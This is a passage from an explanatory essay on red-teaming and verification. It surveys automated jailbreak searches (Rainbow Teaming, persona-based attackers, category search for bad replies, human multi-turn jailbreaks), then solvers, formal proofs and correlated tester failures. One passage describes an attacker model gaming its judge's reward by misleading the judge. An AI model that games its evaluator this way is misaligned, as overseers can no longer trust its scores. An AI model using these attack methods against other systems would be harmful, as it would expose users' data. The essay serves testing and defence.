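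That number looks less impressive next to the published examples. In one, Llama 2 declined to describe playing college football because this was "not a real or possible activity", and the judge gave the reply a 51% probability of being toxic. A reply claiming that children can't do anything for their parents got 85%. Both replies are wrong, but few people would call them toxic. The attacker's reward came from the judge, so the attacker could increase it by misleading the judge as well as by getting toxic replies from the target.

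### Quality-diversity search

Novelty rewards encourage any difference in wording or meaning, whether or not it matters for safety. In quality-diversity search, designers specify which differences matter, and the program looks for a good attack of each kind. *Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) arranges these kinds in a grid, with the type of harm on one axis and the style of attack on the other. Each cell holds the best prompt found so far for that combination.

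A small grid for the shop's assistant might look like this, with invented scores for how much of a neighbour's order the assistant reveals.

| | Customer claims to be a relative | Customer claims an emergency |
|---|---|---|
| **Wants the address** | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| **Wants the contents** | 0.4 | Empty |

The search might then go through three rounds:

1. It takes the prompt that scored 0.7 and asks the attacker to rewrite it for the empty cell. The new prompt scores 0.3, and the search keeps it because the cell had nothing in it.
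2. It rewrites that new prompt to ask for the address instead. The result scores 0.5 and replaces the prompt that scored 0.2.
3. It rewrites the 0.5 prompt for a customer who claims to be a relative. The result scores 0.6, which doesn't beat 0.7, so the search discards it.

A search for the single best attack would have discarded both prompts that this search added. In round 2, a weak prompt also led to a better one in another cell. This mattered in the real experiments, where versions that started from scratch each time, or changed prompts only within their own cells, did worse.

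Rainbow Teaming differs from the example in a few details. Its judge picks the worse of two replies, because a numerical score can reach its maximum and then no longer distinguish between prompts. The search also visits cells with weak attacks more often and rejects a new prompt that is too similar to the one it came from.

Samvelyan and colleagues searched for a prompt that worked for each combination of ten types of harm and ten styles of attack. After 2,000 rounds, GPT-4 judged that about 92% of the 100 saved prompts worked against small versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3, and 98% worked against two other small models. The search had therefore found a working attack for nearly every combination. Gopher's rates of 3.7% and 40% aren't comparable, because they counted every question the attacker asked.

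Even if developers fix every failure a search finds, the share of the grid it has covered puts no limit on how severe the worst remaining failure is. Shihab and Afrin (2026), in *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models*, tested this on a simulated grid of 576 cells, each with a known severity. They treated each cell's failure as repaired once the search reached it. With 82% of the cells covered, the worst remaining failure was still 95% as severe as the worst one at the start. With 96% covered, it was 62% as severe.

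They also warn that new families of attack may lie outside the grid. The shop's grid, for example, has no row or column for language. A Spanish prompt could replace the English one in a cell by scoring higher, but nothing would direct the search toward one.

Researchers have tried other ways of organising the search. *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety* (2026) describes a search over named strategies, which makes the results easier for developers to understand but leaves a smaller space to search. *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that replaces the grid with groups based on how compatible the attacks' texts are, so nobody has to list categories in advance. But two texts can look very different and exploit the same weakness, so the search still depends on somebody's idea of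 similarity.

### Searching among ordinary requests

When a program refines an attack over many rounds, the result may be something no customer would type. In *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character*, Rahn, Qi and colleagues (2026) therefore searched for categories of ordinary requests that often lead to bad replies. A category is a plain description that thousands of requests might fit, such as "the query is in Chinese and asks about family roles".

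The research came out of a fellowship programme at Anthropic. The team collected 1.4 million requests that people had sent to chatbots or written for training data, and had a model describe each one. They used this data to train one model to propose categories and another to write realistic requests for a given category. To score a category, they generated 16 requests, collected the target's replies and averaged the judge's scores for how badly the replies broke a principle, such as "the assistant should not be sexist". The 12 principles they used came from Anthropic's 2023 constitution for Claude.

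They compared two search rules:

- Category-level reinforcement learning trains the model that proposes categories. It leaves the model that writes the requests alone, so the requests stay natural even when the search has concentrated on a few categories.
- Query-category iteration keeps the five worst-scoring exchanges found so far. Claude 3.7 Sonnet describes what their requests have in common, and this becomes the new category. The program then tries requests that fit all of the description, some of it or none of it, keeps the five worst exchanges again and repeats. Trying parts of the description helps to isolate what causes the failure.

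The iterative method tended to settle quickly on whatever it found early, so the researchers ran 15 separate searches and took the best result.

Both methods did much better than choosing categories at random with the same budget of 102,400 requests. The table gives the average score of the worst category each method found. Higher scores mean worse behaviour.

| Target and principle | Random choice | Reinforcement learning | Iteration |
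|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, AI supremacy | 2.87 | 11.7 | 10.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, religious discrimination | −0.90 | 4.84 | 5.32 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini, AI supremacy | 1.46 | 10.9 | 10.1 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini, illegal activity | −1.63 | 2.40 | 2.13 |

Each principle has a different scale, and a score doesn't translate into a share of bad replies. But the comparison shows that the searches found categories that a simulation of ordinary use with the same number of requests would probably have missed.

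Many of the worst categories contained requests that openly asked for bad behaviour. To find less obvious categories, the researchers gave such requests the lowest possible score. They then found that Claude Sonnet 4 produced sexist stereotypes when users wanted funny names for women's courses, and that GPT-4.1 Mini included weapons in lists of useful things to have in prison. Llama 3.1 8B often predicted that AI would rule humanity when asked in Chinese for a timeline of future technology. Rahn and colleagues say they hadn't anticipated many of these failures. They add that the Llama failure was far more likely when the request was in Chinese and also asked for a list, a combination few testers would think to try.

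The models are old, but the method would suit the shop. If its records include customers who write in Spanish, the search can cover Spanish without anyone suggesting it. It would help less with long conversations. The researchers used only the first message of each one, so the search would miss a leak that takes four messages to produce.

Auditing agents, which are language models that play the user over many turns, can look for such leaks. An agent sometimes also simulates the target's tools, and it usually starts from a scenario that a researcher has written. The shop's developers might write one about a widow trying to sort out her late husband's orders, and the agent would improvise her messages in response to the assistant. The developers don't have to write each message, but the agent explores only the situations they thought of, much as a quality-diversity search explores only the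 cells of its grid.

### Simulated identities

If people's backgrounds influence what they try, an attacker that pretends to be many different people might search more widely. *Persona Teaming* (Deng, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested this by adding personas to RainbowPlus, a successor to Rainbow Teaming. The attacker was given a description of a person and rewrote a prompt as that person might. The researchers wrote four personas themselves: a political strategist and a historical revisionist as expert red-teamers, and a stay-at-home mother and a yoga instructor as regular users. In other versions, a model invented a persona to suit each prompt.

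With 2,000 prompts per version, the attack success rate rose from 11% without personas to 28% with the historical revisionist. GPT-4o was the attacker, the target and the judge, so the result might have been specific to that model. *PersonaTeaming* (Deng, Jha and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment on six targets, again with GPT-4o as attacker and judge. The table shows the averages. The diversity score is higher when the prompts share fewer words.

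| Persona | Attack success rate | Diversity score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.3% | 0.592 |
| Historical revisionist | 25.7% | 0.580 |
| Political strategist | 21% | 0.553 |
| Stay-at-home mother | 14.3% | 0.565 |
| Yoga instructor | 13.3% | 0.633 |
| Invented red-teamers | 22.3% | 0.632 |
| Invented users | 16.0% | 0.670 |

Expert personas made attacks more successful, and the invented ones did so without making the attacks less varied. The two fixed user personas had slightly beaten the baseline in 2025, but did worse than it on the wider set of targets.

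It is harder to say whether personas widen the search. The diversity score only compares words, so a yoga instructor persona that mentions yoga can raise it without exposing a new kind of failure. Every version also started from the same harmful requests, taken from an existing benchmark called HarmBench. A persona could change who was asking and why, but the harm usually stayed the same. For example, the shop could have an attacker pose as a hundred different customers who all want a neighbour's address. Deng and colleagues describe their personas as sometimes "fairly stereotypical" and far from covering people's real experience.

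They also built a tool that lets people write their own personas, and tried it with 11 professionals who evaluate or red-team AI. All 11 were surprised by some of the prompts generated from their own descriptions, and said they wouldn't have thought of those directions. Some were more willing to push towards harmful content when writing about an invented person than about themselves. These reports are better evidence of a wider search than the diversity scores, although they come from only a few people. Each participant also worked by hand for ten minutes before using personas for thirty, so the study can't separate the tool's effect from the effects of practice and extra time.

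### Comparing programs with people

Published comparisons of automated and human red-teaming disagree, mostly because they give humans and automated attacks different tasks. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues asked experienced red-teamers to attack defended models. On three defences, the humans' success rate on harmful requests was 20 to 65 percentage points higher than that of six automated attacks combined.

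The people and the programs attempted the same requests on the same targets, but most other conditions differed. The people could hold a conversation, while the programs had to succeed with a single message. Each person had up to 30 minutes per attempt, and up to three people could attempt the same request. Two of the programs could use the model's internal calculations, which the people couldn't see. The paper advises caution in comparing the figures. The result shows that a model's resistance to those six programs is weak evidence that it would resist a patient person, but a program that could also hold a conversation might have done much better.

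Hong and colleagues concluded the opposite. Sixteen people, drawn from the researchers and their colleagues, each spent five minutes trying to get toxic replies from Llama 2. They produced 100 test cases, none of which the judge classed as toxic. The automated search had found 196 that were, but it had tried roughly 40,000 prompts, so only about 0.5% of its attempts succeeded. If people succeeded equally often, 100 attempts would all fail about 61% of the time (0.9951^100). The trial therefore gives no reason to think that people were worse per attempt. The testers were also looking for replies that a person would find toxic, and had little reason to pursue a strange remark about college football.

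The Gopher experiment suggests that people and programs may find different failures. The researchers listed the 100 phrases most associated with offensive replies, and 37 of them never appeared in the human dataset. Again the datasets differed greatly in size, with half a million generated questions against 2,598 human ones, and the people hadn't been attacking that chatbot. A difference in style is harder to explain by dataset size alone. The judge classed 36% of the human questions as offensive, compared with 2.3% of those from the untrained attacker. People mostly tried to provoke the chatbot, while the program often got an offensive answer to an innocent question.

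The contestants who outdid automated search in Nasr and colleagues' tests also had an advantage in numbers, as there were more than 500 of them. The shop would benefit more from knowing what each method finds for the same money. A program can try a request in ten languages for a few cents, while a person may be better at noticing that a polite refusal has confirmed the neighbour's address.

### What the designers still decide

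Automated searches often start from a list of harms that someone else wrote. *RainbowPlus* (2025) describes a search that starts with prompts from existing red-teaming datasets and takes its grid from a published list of risks. Those datasets often inherit their definitions of harm from earlier ones, so a program can spend thousands of rounds exploring what a few researchers thought of years before. A more elaborate attacker can have the same limits. The instructions in *CART* (2026) give the attacker a fixed list of risks and forbid it to reuse a fictional organisation or job role unless it also changes several other things. This rule makes the prompts more varied in ways that its designers considered important.

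Each judge applies its own standard of what counts as failure. A person who reads the results can correct a judge that wrongly flags a harmless reply, but when the judge wrongly accepts a harmful one, the search moves on and nobody reads the exchange. The Gopher researchers warn that a whole type of failure can go unnoticed this way. A better judge may not solve the problem, because people also disagree about what counts as failure. When Samvelyan and colleagues had people label 100 exchanges from Rainbow Teaming, two people agreed with each other 83% of the time, and GPT-4 agreed with people 81% of the time.

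Even so, these searches have found things that their designers didn't build into them. Hong and colleagues rewarded toxic replies and new wording, and their attacker found, without being told to try unfinished sentences, that one target tended to complete them instead of treating them as instructions. Rahn and colleagues tested a principle against claiming a human life history, and their search found that Claude Sonnet 4 broke it by reminiscing about a childhood in China when asked for an essay about the Spring Festival. A tester checking that principle would more naturally ask the model where it grew up.

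In both cases, the designers had already decided what counted as a bad reply, and the search found an unexpected way to get one. It can't do the same for failures that the judge doesn't score. None of Rahn and colleagues' 12 principles is about flattery, so a search based on them could have run for weeks on the sycophantic version of GPT-4o without reporting its flattery.

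## Constraint solvers and formal verification

An automated adversary has to run a system on an input to find out what happens. A constraint solver works from the conditions in the program's code, so it can calculate an input that leads to a failure, or show that none exists. Formal verification proves that no input of a stated kind breaks a stated rule.

### Solving for an input

Suppose a program reads a 32-bit whole number x and crashes only when 7x + 3 = 24685. A random x hits this value about once in 4.3 billion (2^32) tries. Coverage-guided fuzzing may do no better, because the program compares the whole number at once. A solver treats the condition as an equation and returns x = 3526.

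A person would subtract 3 and divide by 7. Solvers also have to handle conditions that can't be solved so simply, so many work on the binary digits of x. Since 3 and 24685 are both odd, 7x must be even, and so must x. Its last binary digit is 0, which rules out half of all candidates. Similar reasoning shows that the next digit is 1, and after 32 digits only one candidate remains. When a solver can't deduce a digit this way, it guesses one, works out the consequences and backtracks if it reaches a contradiction.

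If the program crashed only when 2x + 3 = 24684, the solver would report that no input can cause the crash, because the left side is always odd. Random testing would have to cover all 4.3 billion values of x to show this.

Some conditions are too hard for any solver. For example, a password check compares a scrambled version of the input with a stored value, and cryptographers design the scrambling so that nobody can reverse it in a reasonable time.

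### Following the paths through a program

Symbolic execution extends this method to a whole program. A tool runs the program with a symbol in place of a number. Wherever the program could take either of two branches, the tool follows both and records the condition for each. A solver then looks for an input that satisfies all the conditions along a path.

In *KLEE*, a talk about the symbolic execution tool of that name, Cadar (2009) describes a faulty absolute-value function. It returns −x when x is negative, as it should, but also when x is 1234.

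| Conditions along the path | Input from the solver | Result |
|---|---|---|
| x is below 0 | −2 | 2 |
| x is at least 0 and equals 1234 | 1234 | −1234 |
| x is at least 0 and does not equal 1234 | 3 | 3 |

Three tests run every path, and nobody had to suspect that the input 1234 would fail. But returning −1234 doesn't crash the program, so a tool that checks only for crashes will miss the mistake. To catch it, the developer has to state a property, such as "the result is never negative".

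Given that property, a solver can also find a failure on the first path, when x is −2,147,483,648. The largest signed 32-bit integer is 2,147,483,647, so this value has no positive counterpart, and on most computers negating it gives the same negative number. The function would therefore break the property even without the mistake about 1234. A solver that treated x as an integer of unlimited size would miss this failure, so the solver also depends on an accurate description of the computer.

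Each extra branch in a program can double the number of paths through it. Patrice Godefroid, Michael Levin and David Molnar illustrated this in their 2008 description of SAGE, a Microsoft tool that tests programs by generating files for them to read. Their example program compares four characters with "bad!" and crashes if at least three match. The four comparisons create 2^4 = 16 paths, five of which lead to a crash. A random four-byte input crashes the program about once in 4.2 million tries.

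SAGE runs a program on an ordinary input, such as "good", and records the conditions along the path the program takes. It then reverses one condition at a time and solves for an input that follows each new path, which gives "bood", "gaod", "godd" and "goo!". Repeating this soon leads to inputs such as "badd", which crashes the program.

A program with 30 independent comparisons would have more than a billion paths, and a loop that can repeat any number of times makes the number of paths unlimited. A tool can usually follow only some of them, so it can run every line of the program and still miss most combinations of branches.

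Even so, these tools found failures that years of other testing had missed. In the 2008 paper *KLEE*, Cadar, Dunbar and Engler introduced a tool of the same name and tested all 89 programs in Coreutils, a set of basic commands installed on millions of Unix systems. KLEE's tests ran over 90% of the lines in each program on average, significantly more than the developers' own tests did. Across 452 programs, KLEE found 56 serious bugs, including three in Coreutils that had gone unnoticed for more than 15 years. One input, the unfinished formatting instruction "%0", crashed a program that prints sequences of numbers.

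Godefroid and colleagues later reported that SAGE had found about a third of the bugs that file fuzzing revealed during the development of Windows 7. Microsoft usually ran SAGE last, so the company's other methods had already missed those bugs.

Both tools mostly looked for crashes and similar errors. Cadar and colleagues also compared Coreutils programs with supposedly identical ones from another collection, and the differences revealed wrong results that caused no crash. The comparison served as an oracle, as metamorphic relations do, so they didn't have to specify each correct answer.

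### Bounds on a neural network

Symbolic execution suits programs with explicit branches. A neural network mostly multiplies and adds numbers, but many networks also contain ReLU units, which leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into 0. Verifiers handle these by calculating bounds that hold for every input in a region.

Suppose a tiny network takes a number x between −1 and 1 and outputs y = ReLU(x) − x. Its developers want to prove that y never exceeds 1.5. A thousand passing tests would leave infinitely many values of x untested. The table shows three ways to calculate an upper bound on y that holds for every x in the range.

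| Method | Reasoning | Upper bound on y |
|---|---|---|
| Bound each term separately | ReLU(x) is at most 1, and −x is at most 1. | 2 |
| Put a straight line above the ReLU | In this range, ReLU(x) is at most (x + 1)/2, so y is at most (1 − x)/2. | 1 |
| Split the range at 0 | If x is 0 or more, y is 0. If x is negative, y is −x. | 1 |

The bound of 2 is correct but too loose to prove the property, because it combines the ReLU's value at x = 1 with the value of −x at x = −1. Either of the other methods proves it. Splitting is exact here, but a network with *n* units whose inputs could each be positive or negative may need 2^n cases. Leading verifiers therefore use straight-line bounds and split only where those bounds are too loose.

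A proof shows that no input in a stated region breaks a stated property. If the property is false, the verifier may find a counterexample, a failing input that developers can examine.

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe the latest annual contest between such tools. It set 3,618 problems on 553 networks, including these:

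| Network | Parameters | Property to prove or refute |
|---|---|---|
| Controller for a simulated quadrotor | 275 | The controller keeps the aircraft stable within a certain range of conditions. |
| Vision transformers that classify small pictures | 68,000–76,000 | The label stays the same if every colour value changes by at most 1/255 of its range. |
| Generators of road pictures | 500,000–68 million | A picture shows a vehicle at about the requested distance. |
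| VGGNet16, a picture classifier | 138 million | The label stays the same when between one and all 150,528 input values change slightly. |

These are the sizes of the networks the contest set, and tools can run out of time before they finish verifying one. Size is also a poor guide to difficulty. The vision transformers are much smaller networks than the picture generators, but they have 3,072 inputs instead of five. The contest's designers gave the transformers only two or three layers because transformers are hard to verify.

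VGGNet16 has about as many parameters as the small version of GPT-2 that Hong and colleagues used as an attacker, and current language models are far larger. Even with more computing power, someone would still have to define the region. One set of problems in the contest involves a network that classifies sentences after another program has turned each into 30 numbers. A verifier can check all nearby sets of numbers, but someone has to decide whether they correspond to sentences with similar meanings. Defining the set of all conversations in which a customer is trying to get a neighbour's address would be even harder.

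For the largest models, one current kind of proof instead shows which model answered a prompt. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a tool that lets customers verify this, at an overhead of 70 to 95 times. If the shop's assistant leaked an address, such a proof could show which model wrote the reply, but it wouldn't have prevented the leak.

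### Proofs for 123 software libraries

Proving properties of ordinary code has recently become much easier. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Proofs like these used to take experts years.

The researchers began with fuzz tests from Google's OSS-Fuzz. They turned each test's expected outcome into a statement about all inputs, and Claude wrote a proof that the statement was true. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) gives the scope. The proofs cover 239 entry points, the places where the fuzz tests pass data to a library. From each of these, the program exits normally, without a crash, memory error or failed internal check, under the following conditions:

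- The input is smaller than 64 MB.
- The program runs as a single thread, with its supporting libraries built in and a fixed amount of memory.
- The processor is of a type called RISC-V, and both it and the Linux operating system behave as the researchers' model describes.

The number of possible inputs below 64 MB has more than 150 million digits, so no fuzzer could try a noticeable share of them. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. One was a memory error in libexpat, a library that reads structured text files.

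The proofs run to about 180 million lines, but nobody has to read them because a small program checks every step. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that this makes proofs an ideal job for language models, because the checker rejects any invalid proof and makes the model try again. By contrast, when models write tests from buggy code, a mistaken test can pass and make the bug look like correct behavior. A proof checker can't catch the equivalent mistake in the property being proved, though, because a proof of the wrong property can still be valid.

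In this project, the property to be proved was mostly that the program doesn't crash. The faulty StringUtils.equals method could satisfy that property even though it returned "false" for two identical texts. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) explains that such bugs break implicit rules about how software should work and rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. The entry points also came from the fuzz tests, so if developers never connected a function to the fuzzer, the proof doesn't cover it either.

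The conditions also exclude much ordinary use. Most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors, as Anthropic acknowledges in a passage quoted in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026). This matters because machine code differs between types of processor. One function that Leip's team had to reason about, which compares two pieces of text, has 316 instructions and 45 jumps in the x86 version they encountered, compared with 14 and 4 in a simple RISC-V version. The team proved a security property of a complete x86 program, but they assumed one specific model of processor, among other things.

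Proofs can also cover more than crashes. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to prove security properties of code from the messaging app Signal, including that someone who steals a user's current keys can't use them to read earlier messages. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which depend on about 26,000 lines that state the properties and describe how the processor works. People have to trust those 26,000 lines, and reading them is a lot of work, though far less than checking the proofs by hand. The result applies to a test program for one-to-one messaging, not to the whole Signal library (EconoTimes, *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness*, 2026).

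### Proving the code around an agent

The shop's developers may get more from a proof about their database code than from one about the language model. Suppose the assistant can read orders only through a function that gets the customer's identity from the website's login, and the developers prove that this function never returns another customer's order, whatever input the model gives it. The model then can't reveal such an order, even if the customer writes in Spanish or spreads the request over eight messages, because it never receives the order.

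Formal verification doesn't depend on developers' beliefs about which conversations are dangerous, but developers still choose which property to verify. For example, a courier might write "left with Maria Ortiz at number 14" on a customer's own order. The order-lookup function correctly returns that order, and the assistant can then tell the customer where Maria Ortiz lives. The guarantee against leaks also assumes that the assistant has no other source of customer data, such as notes saved from earlier conversations.

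Developers have begun to apply formal methods to the code that runs agents. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) describe how Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's Claude Code, had Claude Opus 5.5 write a formal description of the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents. He got 16 sets of bug fixes from a couple of short prompts. Tolmach and Klaus welcome the fixes but point out that they don't show the code is now correct. A proof applies to the formal description, so if Claude misunderstood the code, the description can satisfy a property that the code breaks. The library and Signal proofs avoid this problem by working on the compiled program itself, although they still need an accurate description of the processor.

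### Failures outside a proof

Verified systems have failed in ways that their proofs didn't cover. One example is lean-zip, a data compression program written in Lean, a programming language and proof checker. Lorica (2026), in *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards*, explains that lean-zip's developers proved that compressing data and then decompressing it always restores the original. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports that fuzzing lean-zip exposed a memory error in Lean's runtime, the supporting software that every Lean program needs to run. The proof covered the compression program and assumed that the runtime worked correctly.

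In 2017, Pedro Fonseca and colleagues examined three verified systems that each ran across several computers and found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or gave users wrong results. The bugs came from false assumptions, mostly at the boundary between verified and unverified code. They found no errors in the complicated rules for coordinating the computers, where such systems often go wrong, so the proofs had probably prevented many failures.

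In 2017, Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens showed how to attack the procedure that Wi-Fi devices use to agree on an encryption key. Other researchers had published a proof of its security in 2005. The attack made a device reinstall a key it was already using, which could let an attacker read its traffic. The proof's model didn't include installing the key, so the attack didn't contradict the proof.

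Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about the method but says the label "formally verified" doesn't give him much confidence in a system, partly because people use it to mean so many different things. The best reply is that anyone can inspect a written assumption. A company with a different processor can see from Leip's list that the x86 proof doesn't apply to its machines. The assumption that a rule that holds in English holds in every language wasn't written down in the shop's original test suite, so a reviewer had nothing to question.

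Stating assumptions explicitly is an advantage, and the proof checker partly enforces this by rejecting any proof that depends on an unstated one. But the checker works only within the model and can't detect what the model leaves out. Anyone could have compared the 2005 Wi-Fi model with a real device and seen that the model omitted installing the key, but Vanhoef and Piessens didn't publish their attack until 12 years later.

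## Whether more and different testers remove blind spots

Someone new to a system may notice an assumption that its developers never questioned, as Vanhoef and Piessens did with the Wi-Fi proof. Adding testers can therefore reduce blind spots, but only if the new testers find failures that the old ones miss.

### How often two testers miss the same failure

Suppose a system has many failures, and m(x) is the chance that a randomly chosen tester misses failure x. If two such testers work separately, they both miss x with probability m(x)². Averaged over all the failures, the chance that both miss is

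E[m²] = E[m]² + Var(m)

Here E[m] is the average of m(x), and Var(m) is its variance, which measures how much harder some failures are to find than others. If all failures were equally hard to find, the variance would be zero and squaring the average would give the right answer. Otherwise, the result is too low.

Suppose half of the failures are easy to find and half are hard, and each tester misses 10% of the easy ones and 90% of the hard ones. Each tester then misses 50% overall. Squaring that rate predicts that two testers will both miss 25% of the failures, but they actually both miss 1% of the easy ones and 81% of the hard ones, or 41% overall. A failure that the first tester misses is probably a hard one, so the second tester has an 82% chance of missing it too.

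Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, studied the related problem of how often separately written versions of a program fail on the same input. They proved that the versions fail independently only if every input that occurs in use is equally difficult. Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, applied the same mathematics to methods of finding faults.

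If the second tester works differently from the first, the chance that both miss becomes

E[m₁m₂] = E[m₁]·E[m₂] + Cov(m₁, m₂)

The covariance is negative when one tester tends to find what the other misses. In the extreme case, the failures that are hard for one tester are easy for the other. If one tester has a 0.9 probability of missing a failure and the other has a 0.1 probability, both miss it with probability 0.9 × 0.1, or 9%. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) analyses how different methods can reduce shared failures in this way.

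| Testers | Missed by all, if misses were independent | Missed by all, in fact |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 of the same kind | 25% | 41% |
| 5 of the same kind | 3% | 30% |
| 10 of the same kind | 0.1% | 17% |
| 2 with opposite strengths | 25% | 9% |

It would take 17 testers of the same kind to do better than the two with opposite strengths.

Individual testers also differ in ways that nobody planned. Suppose half of the people the shop could hire speak Spanish, and that all of them would find the Spanish leak and nobody else would. Hiring one person at random to test twice leaves a 50% chance of missing the leak. Hiring two people at random reduces it to 25%, even if the shop never suspected that language mattered. Deliberately hiring a Spanish speaker reduces it to zero, but the shop would have to think of Spanish first. If nobody it could hire speaks Spanish, m(x) is 1, and the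 shop won't find the leak however many of these testers it hires.

### Combining two methods

Littlewood and colleagues illustrated their model with an experiment on railway signalling software. Of the 88 computer science students recruited, half were trained to check code by reading it and half to test the running program. Each student then examined two programs, each with eight planted faults of kinds that signalling contractors had made. After some exclusions, the results covered 27 checkers and 36 testers.

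From the share of students who missed each fault, Littlewood and colleagues calculated how many faults a randomly chosen pair would both miss:

| Pair | Program 1 | Program 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Two checkers | 23.5% | 25.3% |
| Two testers | 28.2% | 32.9% |
| One of each | 19.9% | 17.9% |
| One of each, if misses were independent | 19.4% | 21.7% |

In Program 2, the two methods had partly opposite strengths. For example, 15% of checkers and 94% of testers missed one fault, while 81% of checkers and 28% of testers missed another. Program 1 showed no such pattern. There, a checker paired with a tester did slightly worse than they would have if their misses had been independent, but still better than two people using the same method.

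Littlewood and colleagues also proved that if using one method twice would work as well as using a different method twice, using each once always works better. But a much weaker method may not be worth adding, even if it finds some faults that the stronger one misses.

The experimenters chose faults that either method could detect, so the results don't show what happens when neither method can detect a fault. The students also worked alone, so the figures for pairs are calculated. Still, they suggest that a team hiring one more tester should consider someone who works differently. The comparison of testing agents by Shukla and colleagues suggests the same, since each agent found many bugs that the other missed. There is less evidence that differences in background help when testers use the same methods.

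### Independent programmers who made the same mistakes

In N-version programming, several teams each write a program from the same specification, and the system uses the answer that most versions give. Testers can also use the versions as an oracle by running them on many inputs and investigating only the inputs that produce different answers. Both uses depend on different teams making different mistakes.

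*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested this with 27 students at two American universities. Each student separately wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. A program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment.

In a million further tests, six of the 27 programs never failed, and each of the others passed more than 99% of the time. But on 1,255 of the tests, more than one program failed. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, this would have happened on only about 126 tests. On two tests, eight programs failed together.

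One shared mistake was in checking whether three points lie on a straight line. A programmer can do this by measuring the angle at one of the points, which is 0 degrees if the other two are on the same side of it and 180 degrees if they are on opposite sides. More than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. Knight and Leveson blamed gaps in the students' knowledge of geometry, and didn't think the specification caused any of the shared faults they examined. About half of all the faults involved two or more programs, and every shared fault in their preliminary analysis affected students at both universities. Keeping the programmers apart therefore didn't prevent them from overlooking the same things.

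Extra versions can still improve reliability, despite the experiment's result. In a later review, *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) report that groups of three programs that voted on each answer were on average about ten times as reliable as single programs. But some groups were considerably less reliable than some single programs, so a developer couldn't count on this improvement in a particular case.

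### The same experiment with coding agents

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the original specification to AI coding agents. They used 23 models in five agent systems and asked each model for three programs, one each in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 acceptance tests.

Two or more of these programs failed on the same test in 429 of a million new tests, compared with about 115 expected if they failed independently. Most of the shared failures came from conditions that check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger than necessary. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), that circle has a radius of 13, but a circle of radius 5 can contain all three.

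Using a different agent system did little to prevent shared failures. Among pairs of faulty programs from different systems, 87 of 158 failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 34 of 52 pairs from the same system.

Ron and colleagues then tried every group of three programs. Majority voting reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131 per million tests, which they consider strong evidence that the method is useful. However, one very bad program caused 56% of the individual programs' failures, and leaving it out would have reduced the average to 173 without any voting. Voting works well against a mistake that only one program makes but can't help when two of the three make the same mistake.

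### Whether different models fail differently

The launch program is a single task that involves an unusual amount of geometry. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) covered 224 programming-contest problems with 12 models, five programming languages and three prompt styles. They discarded programs that failed any of three basic tests, then combined the rest into voting groups.

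Average reliability rose from 0.88 for single programs to 0.90 for groups of three and 0.91 for groups of five. These gains were 43% and 44% of the gains the groups would have made if their programs had failed independently. The table shows how the figure for groups of five depended on what the programs had in common.

| | All five the same | At least two different |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 24% | 44% |
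| Programming language | 37% | 44% |
| Style of prompt | 42% | 44% |

Changing the model helped most. Changing the prompt made almost no difference, even though one prompt asked for unconventional solutions. This gives some reason to doubt that giving one attacking model several personas can replace using several models, although writing attacks may differ from writing code.

Part of the correlation comes from how Nogueira and colleagues calculated independence. They assumed that all tests in a group were equally hard, so any variation in difficulty shows up as shared failure. The shared failures are still real, because Eckhardt and Lee's formula predicts this effect. Programs shared failures more often on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input, than on ordinary ones.

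Counting different failures can also make a group look more varied than it is. For one problem, 34 faulty programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most had the same underlying error. They used totals such as a grid's dimensions to determine whether values on the grid were connected, without checking how the values were arranged.

No combination of models beat the best single model. GPT-OSS alone had a reliability of 0.98, and the best pair, which included GPT-OSS, reached 0.97. A developer may therefore gain more from using the best model available than from adding weaker ones. The study left out the largest frontier models, which might fail in more varied ways.

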